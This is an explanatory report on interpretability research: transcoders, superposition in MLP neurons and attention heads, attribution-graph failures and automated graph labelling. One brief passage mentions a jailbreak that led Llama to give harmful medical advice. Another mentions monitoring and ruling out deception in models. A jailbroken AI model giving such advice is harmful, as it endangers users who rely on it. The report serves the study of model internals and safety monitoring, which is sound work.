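In its graph for one prompt, a TopK transcoder had two features whose strongest examples were all the word "red". Each feature was close to a weighted sum of four neurons, none of which stands for red alone. This looks like a dictionary separating a concept from polysemantic neurons, as the theory of superposition predicts. However, another public transcoder's graph for the same prompt contained only copies of the original neurons, including the one that responds to both "red" and "transparent".

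Transcoders can also make graphs more complete. Google's public transcoders for Gemma 3 4B had higher replacement scores than pruned neurons when both used 10 to 100 active units per token, but the researchers' own TopK transcoders did not.

### Mild superposition, or superposition in places neither method reads

These results may mean that superposition among MLP neurons was always milder than researchers supposed, at least in the later layers of recent models. Bricken and colleagues found neurons hard to interpret in a one-layer model that had only 512 of them, while a single layer of Gemma 3 4B has 10,240. Arora and colleagues suggest that gated MLPs may let a model store more concepts while keeping few neurons active. Mixture-of-experts models, which divide their neurons into groups and use only a few groups for each token, may strengthen this effect. When Shabalin and Piotrowski repeated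 the word-pair test on a mixture-of-experts version of Gemma 4, neurons passed the check 20.1% of the time, compared with almost never in Gemma 3 4B.

Alternatively, superposition may remain, but mostly where these studies didn't look, since they concentrate on neurons that are strongly active or have a large effect on one answer. Ye and colleagues found that the ten most active neurons accounted for only 16% of the variance in the MLP output in a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B, and 24% in Llama 3.1 8B. The rest comes from weaker activations, which are the hardest to interpret. Many of them might be interference that has little effect on the next token, which would explain why pruned neurons predict so well after a small correction. Or they might jointly represent rarer concepts that matter only on unusual inputs. Tests that average over ordinary text can't distinguish these possibilities.

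A concept can also be spread over several layers. Neurons in layers 10, 11 and 12 might each write part of the same direction to the residual stream, which adds the parts together. A per-layer transcoder covers one part at a time, while a cross-layer feature could combine them. In two public cross-layer transcoders, Shabalin and Piotrowski found that the more of its output a feature wrote to later layers, the less it resembled a neuron. They take this as preliminary evidence that such features are unfaithful, in line with the shortcuts that Lange and colleagues described. But features that correctly combined the parts of a concept from several layers would produce the same pattern. Nearly all the evidence on neuron features comes from per-layer transcoders, so it doesn't settle what Anthropic's cross-layer features for Haiku represent.

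The evidence fits a mixture of the two readings. In late layers, where the model is close to choosing an output word, many strongly active neurons are readable enough to use directly. In early layers, where models handle many specific words and phrases, the word-pair results are hard to explain without superposition. Shabalin and Piotrowski doubt that dictionary learning can resolve superposition among the neurons of a single layer, but they are more hopeful about grouping neurons from different layers into supernodes.

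The third premise therefore doesn't hold for the best-known examples. Researchers can find the main steps from Dallas to Austin, and much of the mechanism for addition, without undoing superposition first, so finding them with a transcoder doesn't show that the transcoder undid it. This weakens the argument, but the conclusion could still be true. If superposition is mild in the layers that determine most answers, it may not be what limits interpretability there, but that would be due to the models' own neurons rather than to replacement models.

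## Which remaining failures come from superposition

The fourth premise is that superposition doesn't cause the remaining failures of replacement models. Error nodes are partly evidence against this, because some of the missing MLP output probably represents rare concepts that have no feature in the dictionary. Researchers have documented several other failures, and the most serious concerns attention, which the original graphs left out by design.

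### Why the model attends where it does

Ameisen and colleagues gave Haiku the text "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", and it continued with "Sally". The attribution graph has a direct edge from features on the first "Sally" to the output, so it shows only that Haiku output "Sally" because "Sally" came earlier, not why Haiku attended to that word instead of "visiting". Earlier research on very small models had already explained this kind of repetition, so Ameisen and colleagues concede that their method could be seen as a step backwards here.

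They found the same problem with a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended. Haiku chose option B, 1945. The graph traced the answer to features on the tokens of option B but didn't show the key step, how Haiku identified 1945 as correct. They report many prompts on which frozen attention made the graphs "essentially useless".

An attention head computes a score for each pair of token positions. The position that receives information supplies a query, and the position that provides it supplies a key. If q and k are the residual streams at the two positions, the score is qᵀWk, where W is a fixed matrix for that head. Suppose a dictionary breaks q into features with strengths aᵢ and directions uᵢ, and k into features with strengths bⱼ and directions vⱼ. Leaving aside bias and error terms, the score is then

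score = Σᵢⱼ aᵢ bⱼ (uᵢᵀ W vⱼ).

Each term belongs to a pair of features. If a query feature has a strength of 2, a key feature has a strength of 3 and the number in brackets is 0.5, the pair adds 3 to the score. Doubling both strengths raises this to 12. An ordinary edge can't represent this because it has one source and is linear in that source's strength. The number of pairs also grows quickly. With 100 active features at each position, there are 10,000 feature pairs per head for a single pair of tokens.

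Four months after *Circuit Tracing*, *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) calculated these terms for Haiku and ranked them by size. It also calculated how much each head contributes to each edge, so researchers know which heads to examine.

On the "Aunt Sally" prompt, the researchers found two steps. At the first "Sally", features for first names interact with features for titles such as "Aunt" and "Mr.", so certain heads attend to the preceding word and mark "Sally" as the name of an aunt. At the second "Aunt", other heads attend to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. When the researchers suppressed the aunt-or-uncle features on "Sally", but only where they entered the attention scores of the relevant heads, Haiku stopped repeating "Sally" and suggested generic names for aunts.

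Haiku's answer to the multiple-choice question depended on features that mark a correct answer. Some heads generally tend to attend to tokens with these features, and do so more strongly when the context calls for choosing an option. Kamath and colleagues tested this by suppressing the features on option B and adding them to A or C, and report that the results supported their explanation. They still couldn't fully explain how Haiku had recognized 1945 as correct, because error nodes hid the inputs that came from the question.

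The method also traced how Haiku answers "Yes" when asked whether a banana is yellow. One set of attention heads attends from the colour to "banana" when the two match, and another set does so when they don't. The researchers had expected Haiku to recall the banana's colour first and then compare, but they found no clear evidence of that. Replacing "yellow" features with "red" ones in the queries of these heads changed the answer to "No". The same heads seem to help check sums such as 18 + 5 = 23.

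These examples are hand-picked, and the method explains attention scores better than it explains the resulting attention. A head converts its scores into weights that add up to 1, so each token's weight also depends on the other tokens' scores. If two tokens have scores of 3 and 1, the first gets 88% of the attention. If the second token's score rises to 3, the first gets 50%, although its own score hasn't changed. Researchers still have to look for such effects by hand.

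Information can travel between two transcoder features several layers apart through many combinations of heads. With five layers, and a choice at each of going through one of 10 heads or skipping the layer, there are 11⁵, or about 161,000, routes, even if we ignore stops at other tokens. Kamath and colleagues avoided this by using sparse autoencoders on the residual stream at every layer, so that each edge spans only one layer. But the edges through MLP layers are then no longer linear, which is the problem transcoders were meant to solve. So the best published explanations of attention in Haiku don't come from the replacement model.

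The failures that come from freezing attention don't at first appear to be caused by superposition, because researchers froze attention to keep the edges linear and would have needed to do so even in a model with one neuron per concept.

### Behaviour spread over several heads

Superposition is also a problem when researchers try to say what each attention head does. In an attention layer, it would mean that the layer carries out more behaviours than it has heads, with each behaviour shared among heads and each head taking part in several behaviours. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2025) cites heads that turn "Monday" into "Tuesday" but also help to form acronyms and copy text. It also describes a toy example from Anthropic in which two heads perform five separate behaviours.

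In *Progress on Attention*, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic looked for the same thing in the company's 18-layer language model. They trained a kind of transcoder whose features move between tokens, each using its own mixture of heads, and compared it with a version that tied every feature to a single head. The single-head version usually needed two to four times as many active features to reach the same error, and its features more often linked unrelated tokens. If each behaviour belonged to one head, the restriction should have made little difference.

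A behaviour can involve several heads because they are redundant, so needing several heads doesn't prove superposition. Kamath and colleagues had to intervene on 3 to 10% of Haiku's heads to stop it repeating "Sally", and they suspect that later heads compensate when earlier ones stop attending. Fewer than half as many heads were enough when they froze the attention of all the others. But redundancy alone wouldn't explain why single-head features linked unrelated tokens. Jermyn and colleagues consider their result moderate evidence for superposition and ask readers to treat it like preliminary work shown at a lab meeting.

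Behaviours may also be spread across layers. Jermyn and colleagues trained an autoencoder on the information carried by the heads of layers 4 and 10 together. At the same error, it needed about half as many active features as separate autoencoders for the two layers.

#### Replacing the attention layers

The obvious remedy is to train more readable replacements for attention layers, as transcoders are for MLPs. Jermyn and colleagues trained a wide attention layer with many simple heads to imitate an original layer. They found some readable heads but ran into training problems they couldn't solve.

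He and colleagues got further with a layer they call Lorsa, in which each head writes in only one direction and few heads are active at once:

| Model | Original heads per layer | Lorsa heads per layer | Active per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 12 | about 6,000 | 64 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32 | about 32,000 | 128 |

On "36+62=" in Llama, three Lorsa heads bring the first number to the end of the prompt. One responds to numbers from 27 to 43, one to numbers ending in 4, 5 or 6, and one to numbers ending in 6, 7 or 8. Only 36 satisfies all three. In automated tests on Pythia, Lorsa heads were about as easy to interpret as autoencoder features. They scored higher in 6 of 24 comparisons, lower in 3, and showed no clear difference in the other 15.

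About a quarter of the Lorsa heads correspond to behaviour spread over several original heads, so studying the original heads one at a time can mislead. But the figure also suggests that most attention behaviours are carried out mainly by one head.

Lorsa is better at separating what heads write than why they attend. Dozens of Lorsa heads share each set of query and key weights, because performance fell sharply when He and colleagues gave the queries and keys fewer dimensions. Most of the heads were also inactive. Lorsa tended to make its largest errors on the same tokens as autoencoders trained on the same layer, so the two methods may be missing the same things.

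The OpenMOSS replacement models on Neuronpedia combine Lorsa with transcoders. The group introduced them in February 2026, according to the project page for OpenMOSS's *Llamascopium*. Two months later, Lin, Chanin and Hanna (2026) announced support for Qwen3-1.7B in *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers*. The graphs include attention nodes and list the pairs of query and key features behind each node. They address the "Aunt Sally" failure most directly, though so far in a small model.

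Other researchers have tried to make attention scores easier to interpret. Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, split the query-key space into a few interpretable parts and found that attention is high when queries and keys align within those parts. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) instead trains GPT-2 further so that it attends to fewer tokens. On ten pruned attribution graphs, explaining 90% of the effects took 16.1 times fewer token pairs and 3.4 times fewer heads than in ordinary GPT-2. This helps people who can retrain a model, but it doesn't explain the original.

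The failure to explain attention therefore comes only partly from superposition. Researchers can explain some individual cases without separating overlapping behaviours, but they will have to deal with superposition to give a general account of what each head does.

### Features that matter because they are off

Attribution graphs show only active features, but a model's answer sometimes depends on a feature being suppressed. Lindsey and colleagues found such a case in Haiku, which has features for being unable to answer a question. Features for familiar names suppress them. Haiku answers a question about Michael Jordan partly because the "can't answer" features are off, but it declines to answer one about Michael Batkin, an unfamiliar name.

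This failure would also occur in a network without superposition. Suppose one neuron represents whether a name is familiar, with a value K of 1 if it is and 0 if it isn't, and another represents declining to answer, with the value ReLU(1 − K). When the name is familiar, the second neuron is at zero, so a graph of active neurons leaves it out, even though the network answered because that neuron was off. This failure therefore supports the fourth premise.

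Dictionaries make the search harder because they contain so many candidates. On a given token, nearly all of Haiku's 30 million features are inactive, and almost none of the inactive ones matter. Researchers found the relevant ones by comparing prompts with known and unknown names and keeping every feature active in at least one of the two prompts. This works well if someone already suspects what the model might have done instead. Ameisen and colleagues also propose switching off active features one by one to see which inactive features come on.

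### Strong links between features that never fire together

Superposition clearly causes a different failure, which appears when researchers want to know how a model's features connect in general, rather than how the model behaves on one prompt. They would naturally examine the virtual weights between features, but many of the largest ones are interference.

The triangle of three features from the start of this report shows how this happens. Suppose a later feature, T, reads along the arrow for feature 1. Its virtual weight from feature 1 is 1, and its weights from features 2 and 3 are both −0.5, only because of the angles between the arrows. If features 1 and 2 are never on together, the weight from feature 2 has no effect, because when feature 2 is on alone, T receives −0.5 and stays off, as it would have anyway. But in a list of T's connections, that −0.5 looks the same as a weight that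 really suppresses T.

Ameisen and colleagues examined a feature in the 18-layer model that promotes the names of games. Many of its strongest virtual weights connected it to features with no clear relation to games. They tried to remove the interference by using data on which features are active together. For a source feature i and a target feature j, the adjusted weight is

adjusted weight = V × E[aᵢ aⱼ] / E[aⱼ],

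where V is the virtual weight, aᵢ and aⱼ are the activations, and E is an average over many tokens. If the two are never active together, the average of their product is zero and the link disappears. After this adjustment, many more of the game feature's top connections made sense.

The adjustment for interference creates two problems. It can turn a tiny virtual weight into an important link just because two features often appear together. It also deletes real suppression. If a familiar-name feature reliably switches off the feature for declining to answer, the two are never active together, so their adjusted weight is zero. This kind of connection explains why Haiku answers questions about Michael Jordan.

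Restricting the subject matter worked better. For two-digit addition, Ameisen and colleagues kept only the features active on at least 10 of the 10,000 possible prompts, and most of the remaining links were easy to interpret. For instance, features for sums ending in 5 receive input from features for 6 + 9 and 7 + 8. But researchers can list every possible input for only a few behaviours.

Another approach is to prevent the unwanted links during training. *Sparsely connected cross layer transcoders* describes transcoders in which each feature can depend on only a few earlier ones. Both the features and their connections were often readable. But the results are preliminary, and allowing fewer connections increased the reconstruction error.

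Single-prompt graphs avoid the problem, which is good enough for explaining one answer. But predicting what a model would do on untested inputs requires knowing how its features connect across inputs in general, which superposition still makes hard to work out.

### Features that are too narrow

Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. Each feature that promotes "during" responded to only some of the prompts, and the features became more specific as the dictionary grew. Researchers call this feature splitting. In a related problem, feature absorption, a general feature fails to respond to some of the cases it should cover because narrower features respond to them instead. For example, a feature for US cities might not respond to New York and Los Angeles.

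The sparsity penalty is a more likely cause of this failure than superposition, although the failure looks like unfinished separation of concepts. A dictionary could represent "during" in a passage about a war with two active features, one for the word and one for the subject. A single feature for "during" in passages about wars represents both and incurs only one penalty. Only large dictionaries have room for many such combined features. Olah's toy transcoder also merged features because of the sparsity penalty, although the original layer kept them in separate neurons.

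Some researchers have proposed dictionaries with several levels, which can include both a general feature and its narrower versions. In practice, people who read graphs mostly deal with splitting by merging features into supernodes. That takes time and makes mechanisms hard to compare between prompts, since each prompt may activate a different subset of the "during" features.

#### Automating the labels

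Most of this labour can now be automated. In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) used GPT-5 mini to describe each feature from five example texts and the tokens it promotes. The model then sorted the features into named groups based on those descriptions. This costs about 5 cents for a heavily pruned graph and 60 cents for one with around 585 features, whereas doing it by hand takes a researcher one or two hours.

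Patel and colleagues compared the method's groups with human-made ones on 15 graphs from Gemma 2 2B. In one test, a language model read a group's description and picked which of ten features belonged to the group. When the method grouped only the 50 most influential features, which made its groups about the same size as the human ones, the model chose correctly 81% of the time, compared with 67% for the human groups. This shows that the method's groups are coherent, but it doesn't show that they match steps in Gemma's computation.

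A better test used 100 questions about capitals that require an intermediate step, such as getting from "Dallas" to "Texas". The method found a group for the intermediate place in 97 of them. Suppressing those groups made the correct answer less likely, and amplifying them made it more likely. However, state capitals are the best-understood example in the field, and on arithmetic the labels were too coarse to show the known mechanism.

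In *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, Birardi and Paulo (2026) grouped features by how they respond to a few related prompts, then tested the groups by swapping one US state for another inside Gemma. Their groups changed the answer to Austin for 40 of the 49 other states, compared with 38 for groups made by people and none for random features. The success rate was 73% across all pairs of states, but 42% for company founders and 19% for painters, so the method is less reliable outside the example it was developed on.

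People often label a unit by the words around the point where it is most active. But Arora and colleagues found that the preceding eight tokens accounted well for a neuron's activity only in the first three layers of Llama 3.1 8B, so *ADAG*, the system for neurons described earlier, takes the whole prompt into account. In a jailbreak that got Llama to give harmful medical advice, this approach led them to groups of neurons they could use to steer the behaviour.

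Labels that take little effort to produce also make it possible to search many graphs for surprises. Patel and colleagues annotated graphs for 1,000 snippets from Wikipedia, had a language model choose the ten most promising, and judged two of those interesting. In one, the text described a highway that "begins to follow the North", and Gemma continued it with "Fork". Features for rivers were active although the text hadn't mentioned water, which suggests that Gemma was already working towards the name of a river.

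Researchers have done more to reduce the labour of reading graphs than to reduce any other remaining failure. Superposition isn't the main cause of this labour, because neuron graphs also need their nodes grouped. Automation can't supply information missing from the graph, such as the reason for an attention pattern or the contents of an error node.

### Quantities stored along curves

Some of what models represent doesn't fit the assumption behind all the failures discussed so far, which is that a model stores concepts as separate directions, each active to some degree.

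Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku decides when to start a new line in text with a fixed width. Haiku has to keep track of how many characters the line already contains, although it receives tokens of varying length and never sees the page. They found that it stores the count as a position along a curve that winds through a small number of dimensions. The dictionary covers this curve with a family of features, each active over a range of counts and overlapping with its neighbours. (In another model, as we saw, the clearest features of this kind nearly all had counterparts among the neurons.)

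The curve gives a simpler account of the computation than a graph of features, which describes it as a large number of links between narrow ranges of numbers. Attention heads rotate the curve for the current count relative to the one for the line's width, which gives an estimate of the remaining space. Haiku then represents the remaining space and the length of the next word in perpendicular directions, so a straight line separates the cases where the word fits from those where it is too long.

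The features here aren't false, and the researchers used them to find the curve. Overlap in the triangle is an unwanted effect of storing three unrelated things in two dimensions. But on the curve, the directions for 40 and 41 characters overlap because the numbers are close, and the model uses that overlap. A method that treats all overlap as interference to be removed will break one quantity into many pieces.

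Lewis Smith, then at Google DeepMind, made a broader objection in *The "strong" feature hypothesis could be wrong* (2024). Smith accepts that models represent many concepts as directions, but doubts the strong hypothesis that they represent everything this way, which would make a complete list of features a complete description of the model. He borrows a counterexample from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. An observer might correctly say that a chess program likes to bring its queen out early, even though the program contains no such rule and the tendency results from many other parts working together.

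If language models have tendencies like that, no dictionary will contain a feature for them, however well it handles superposition. This limit would have nothing to do with having too few neurons, but it would undermine the 2022 goal of ruling out deception by checking a complete list of features. The objection doesn't establish how common such tendencies are, and the case studies on Haiku show that at least some important steps do have features.

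### The case for doing something else

In March 2025, the month *Circuit Tracing* appeared, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it would put less work into sparse autoencoders. Its post, *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks* (Smith et al.), describes an attempt to detect harmful intent in users' prompts, including kinds of prompt absent from the training examples. A linear probe, which learns a single direction from labelled activations, did almost perfectly. Classifiers built from a few autoencoder features did worse, especially on the unfamiliar prompts. Training the autoencoders on chat data narrowed the gap but did not close it.

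Researchers can use a linear probe without undoing superposition. If a concept has a direction, labelled examples are enough to find it, no matter how many other concepts overlap with it, so superposition was never the main obstacle to monitoring a known risk. The result is much weaker evidence about discovery, where there are no labels because researchers don't yet know what to look for, and the team didn't test transcoders or attribution graphs. They still found autoencoders somewhat useful for exploring data.

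Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott went further that May in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, an article in the magazine *AI Frontiers*. They argue that years of work have produced little of practical value and that the aim is probably mistaken, because complex systems usually can't be reduced to a mechanism short enough for a person to understand. They would rather study and control the large-scale patterns in a model's activations.

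The Haiku studies are a partial answer. Swapping Texas for California made the model answer Sacramento, which shows that a short explanation can be correct and useful for one step of one answer. In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), Leo Gao of OpenAI defended the larger ambition, pointing to progress in finding circuits that are both simpler and more faithful. Some of that progress comes from models trained with most of their weights at zero, which avoid much of the superposition instead of undoing it afterwards. Barez and colleagues now list the pragmatic and ambitious programmes as separate research orientations, so the disagreement has outlasted the methods that started it.

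Hendrycks and Hiscott's objection is hardest to answer where the explanations are already good. Kamath and colleagues describe their own account of why Haiku repeats an aunt's name as a dramatic oversimplification, because many other pairs of features contribute to the same attention scores. If that is typical, a dictionary that separated every concept perfectly would still leave researchers with more interactions than anyone could follow. The fourth premise would then be largely true of single prompts, but for a reason that would not reassure its supporters. The premise is false for a model's general wiring and for behaviours shared among heads, because the overlap itself is the obstacle there.
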